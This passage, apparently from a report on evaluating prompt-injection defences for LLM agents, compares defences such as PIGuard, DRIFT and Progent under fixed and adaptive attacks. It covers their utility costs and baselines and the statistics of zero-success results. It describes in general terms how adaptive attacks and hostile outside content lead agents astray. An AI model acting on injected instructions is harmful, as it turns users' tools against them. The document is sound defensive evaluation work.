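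Defences outside the model have held up better so far. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a test of nine set-ups with more than 20,000 attacks, in which every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. A check in the application's code, which inspected each response before the user received it, leaked no secrets in 15,000 attacks. This approach may not work for other harms, because software can search for a known password but not for a misleading comparison of pumps.

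*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared fixed and adaptive attacks on ten defences. The next table gives attack success rates against four of these defences on an agent using GPT-4o-mini.

| Defence | What it does | Fixed attacks | Adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | Filters incoming text | 0.0% | 28.0% |
| DataFilter | Filters incoming text | 12.6% | 33.4% |
| ProtectAI | Filters incoming text | 7.2% | 15.4% |
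| DRIFT | Limits the agent's actions | 2.6% | 6.4% |

These attackers knew what kinds of defence exist but not which one they faced, so a better-informed attacker might do more damage.

Attack success also depended on how fully the user specified the task. With no defence, fixed attacks succeeded 43.3% of the time when the user specified the whole task, and 87.5% when the user left the choice of action to outside content, such as a to-do list on a web page. A test that uses only precise requests will therefore make a system look safer than it is for people who make less precise ones.

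A security test should also include harmless tasks, since a defence could stop every attack by blocking everything. Ma and colleagues found that the defence DRIFT reduced the share of ordinary tasks that Claude Haiku 4.5 completed from 70.2% to 45.6%. Progent, which checks each tool call against a set of permissions, lowered task completion by at most seven percentage points.

Narisetty and colleagues got a less favourable result for Progent with a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B. Progent reduced the attack success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an adaptive attack succeeded only 2.6% of the time. But the share of tasks completed while under attack fell from 45% to about 26%, and each task needed about 15 times as many model calls. The small model also wrote Progent's permissions, which may explain some of the difference. An operator should therefore measure task completion and model calls with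 the models it will use.

Tests also need a comparison without the defence. Fixed attacks succeeded against an unprotected Claude Haiku 4.5 only 0.3% of the time, so a low rate with a defence added is almost no evidence that the defence works. Narisetty and colleagues had the same problem with one group of office tasks, where no attack succeeded even against the unprotected agent.

The test should cover the whole system, including its memory, its sub-agents and the people who approve actions. A test of the gateway alone would miss an orchestrator that has its own password for the supplier's website. Agents that are protected separately can also still pass hostile text to one another as instructions.

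### What a result of zero can show

If each attack has a chance p of succeeding, and the attempts are independent, the chance of seeing no successes in n attempts is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

No attack on GPT-5.5 succeeded in the 949 cases of MultiAgentDojo, the benchmark described in the previous section. The next table shows how likely that result would be at different true attack success rates.

| True attack success rate | Chance of no successes in 949 attempts |
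|---|---|
| 0.1% | 39% |
| 0.2% | 15% |
| 0.3% | 6% |
| 0.4% | 2% |
| 1% | less than 0.01% |

The usual 95% confidence interval excludes rates that would produce such a result less than 2.5% of the time. Solving (1 − p)⁹⁴⁹ = 0.025 gives p ≈ 0.39%, which rounds to the upper limit of 0.4% given earlier for GPT-5.5. The simpler 3/n rule, used earlier for testing agents, gives 0.32% because it allows the whole 5% on one side. At a rate of 0.4%, a firm that received 1,000 hostile documents could expect about four successful attacks. Lowering the limit to 0.1% would take about 3,700 attempts without a success.

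The calculation also assumes that the cases are independent. The 949 cases combine 97 user tasks with only 35 attack goals. If repeating a goal with a different task added no new information, the test would amount to 35 attempts, and the true rate could be as high as 10%. The actual upper limit depends on how much the cases have in common.

The calculated limit on the attack success rate applies only to attacks like those in the test. Narisetty and colleagues likewise say that their result with Progent covers the attacks they tried and "not all attacks". PIGuard stopped every fixed attack on all the models Ma and colleagues tested, but adaptive attacks could succeed 28% of the time. Testing ten times as many fixed attacks would have lowered the calculated limit but would not have shown this weakness.
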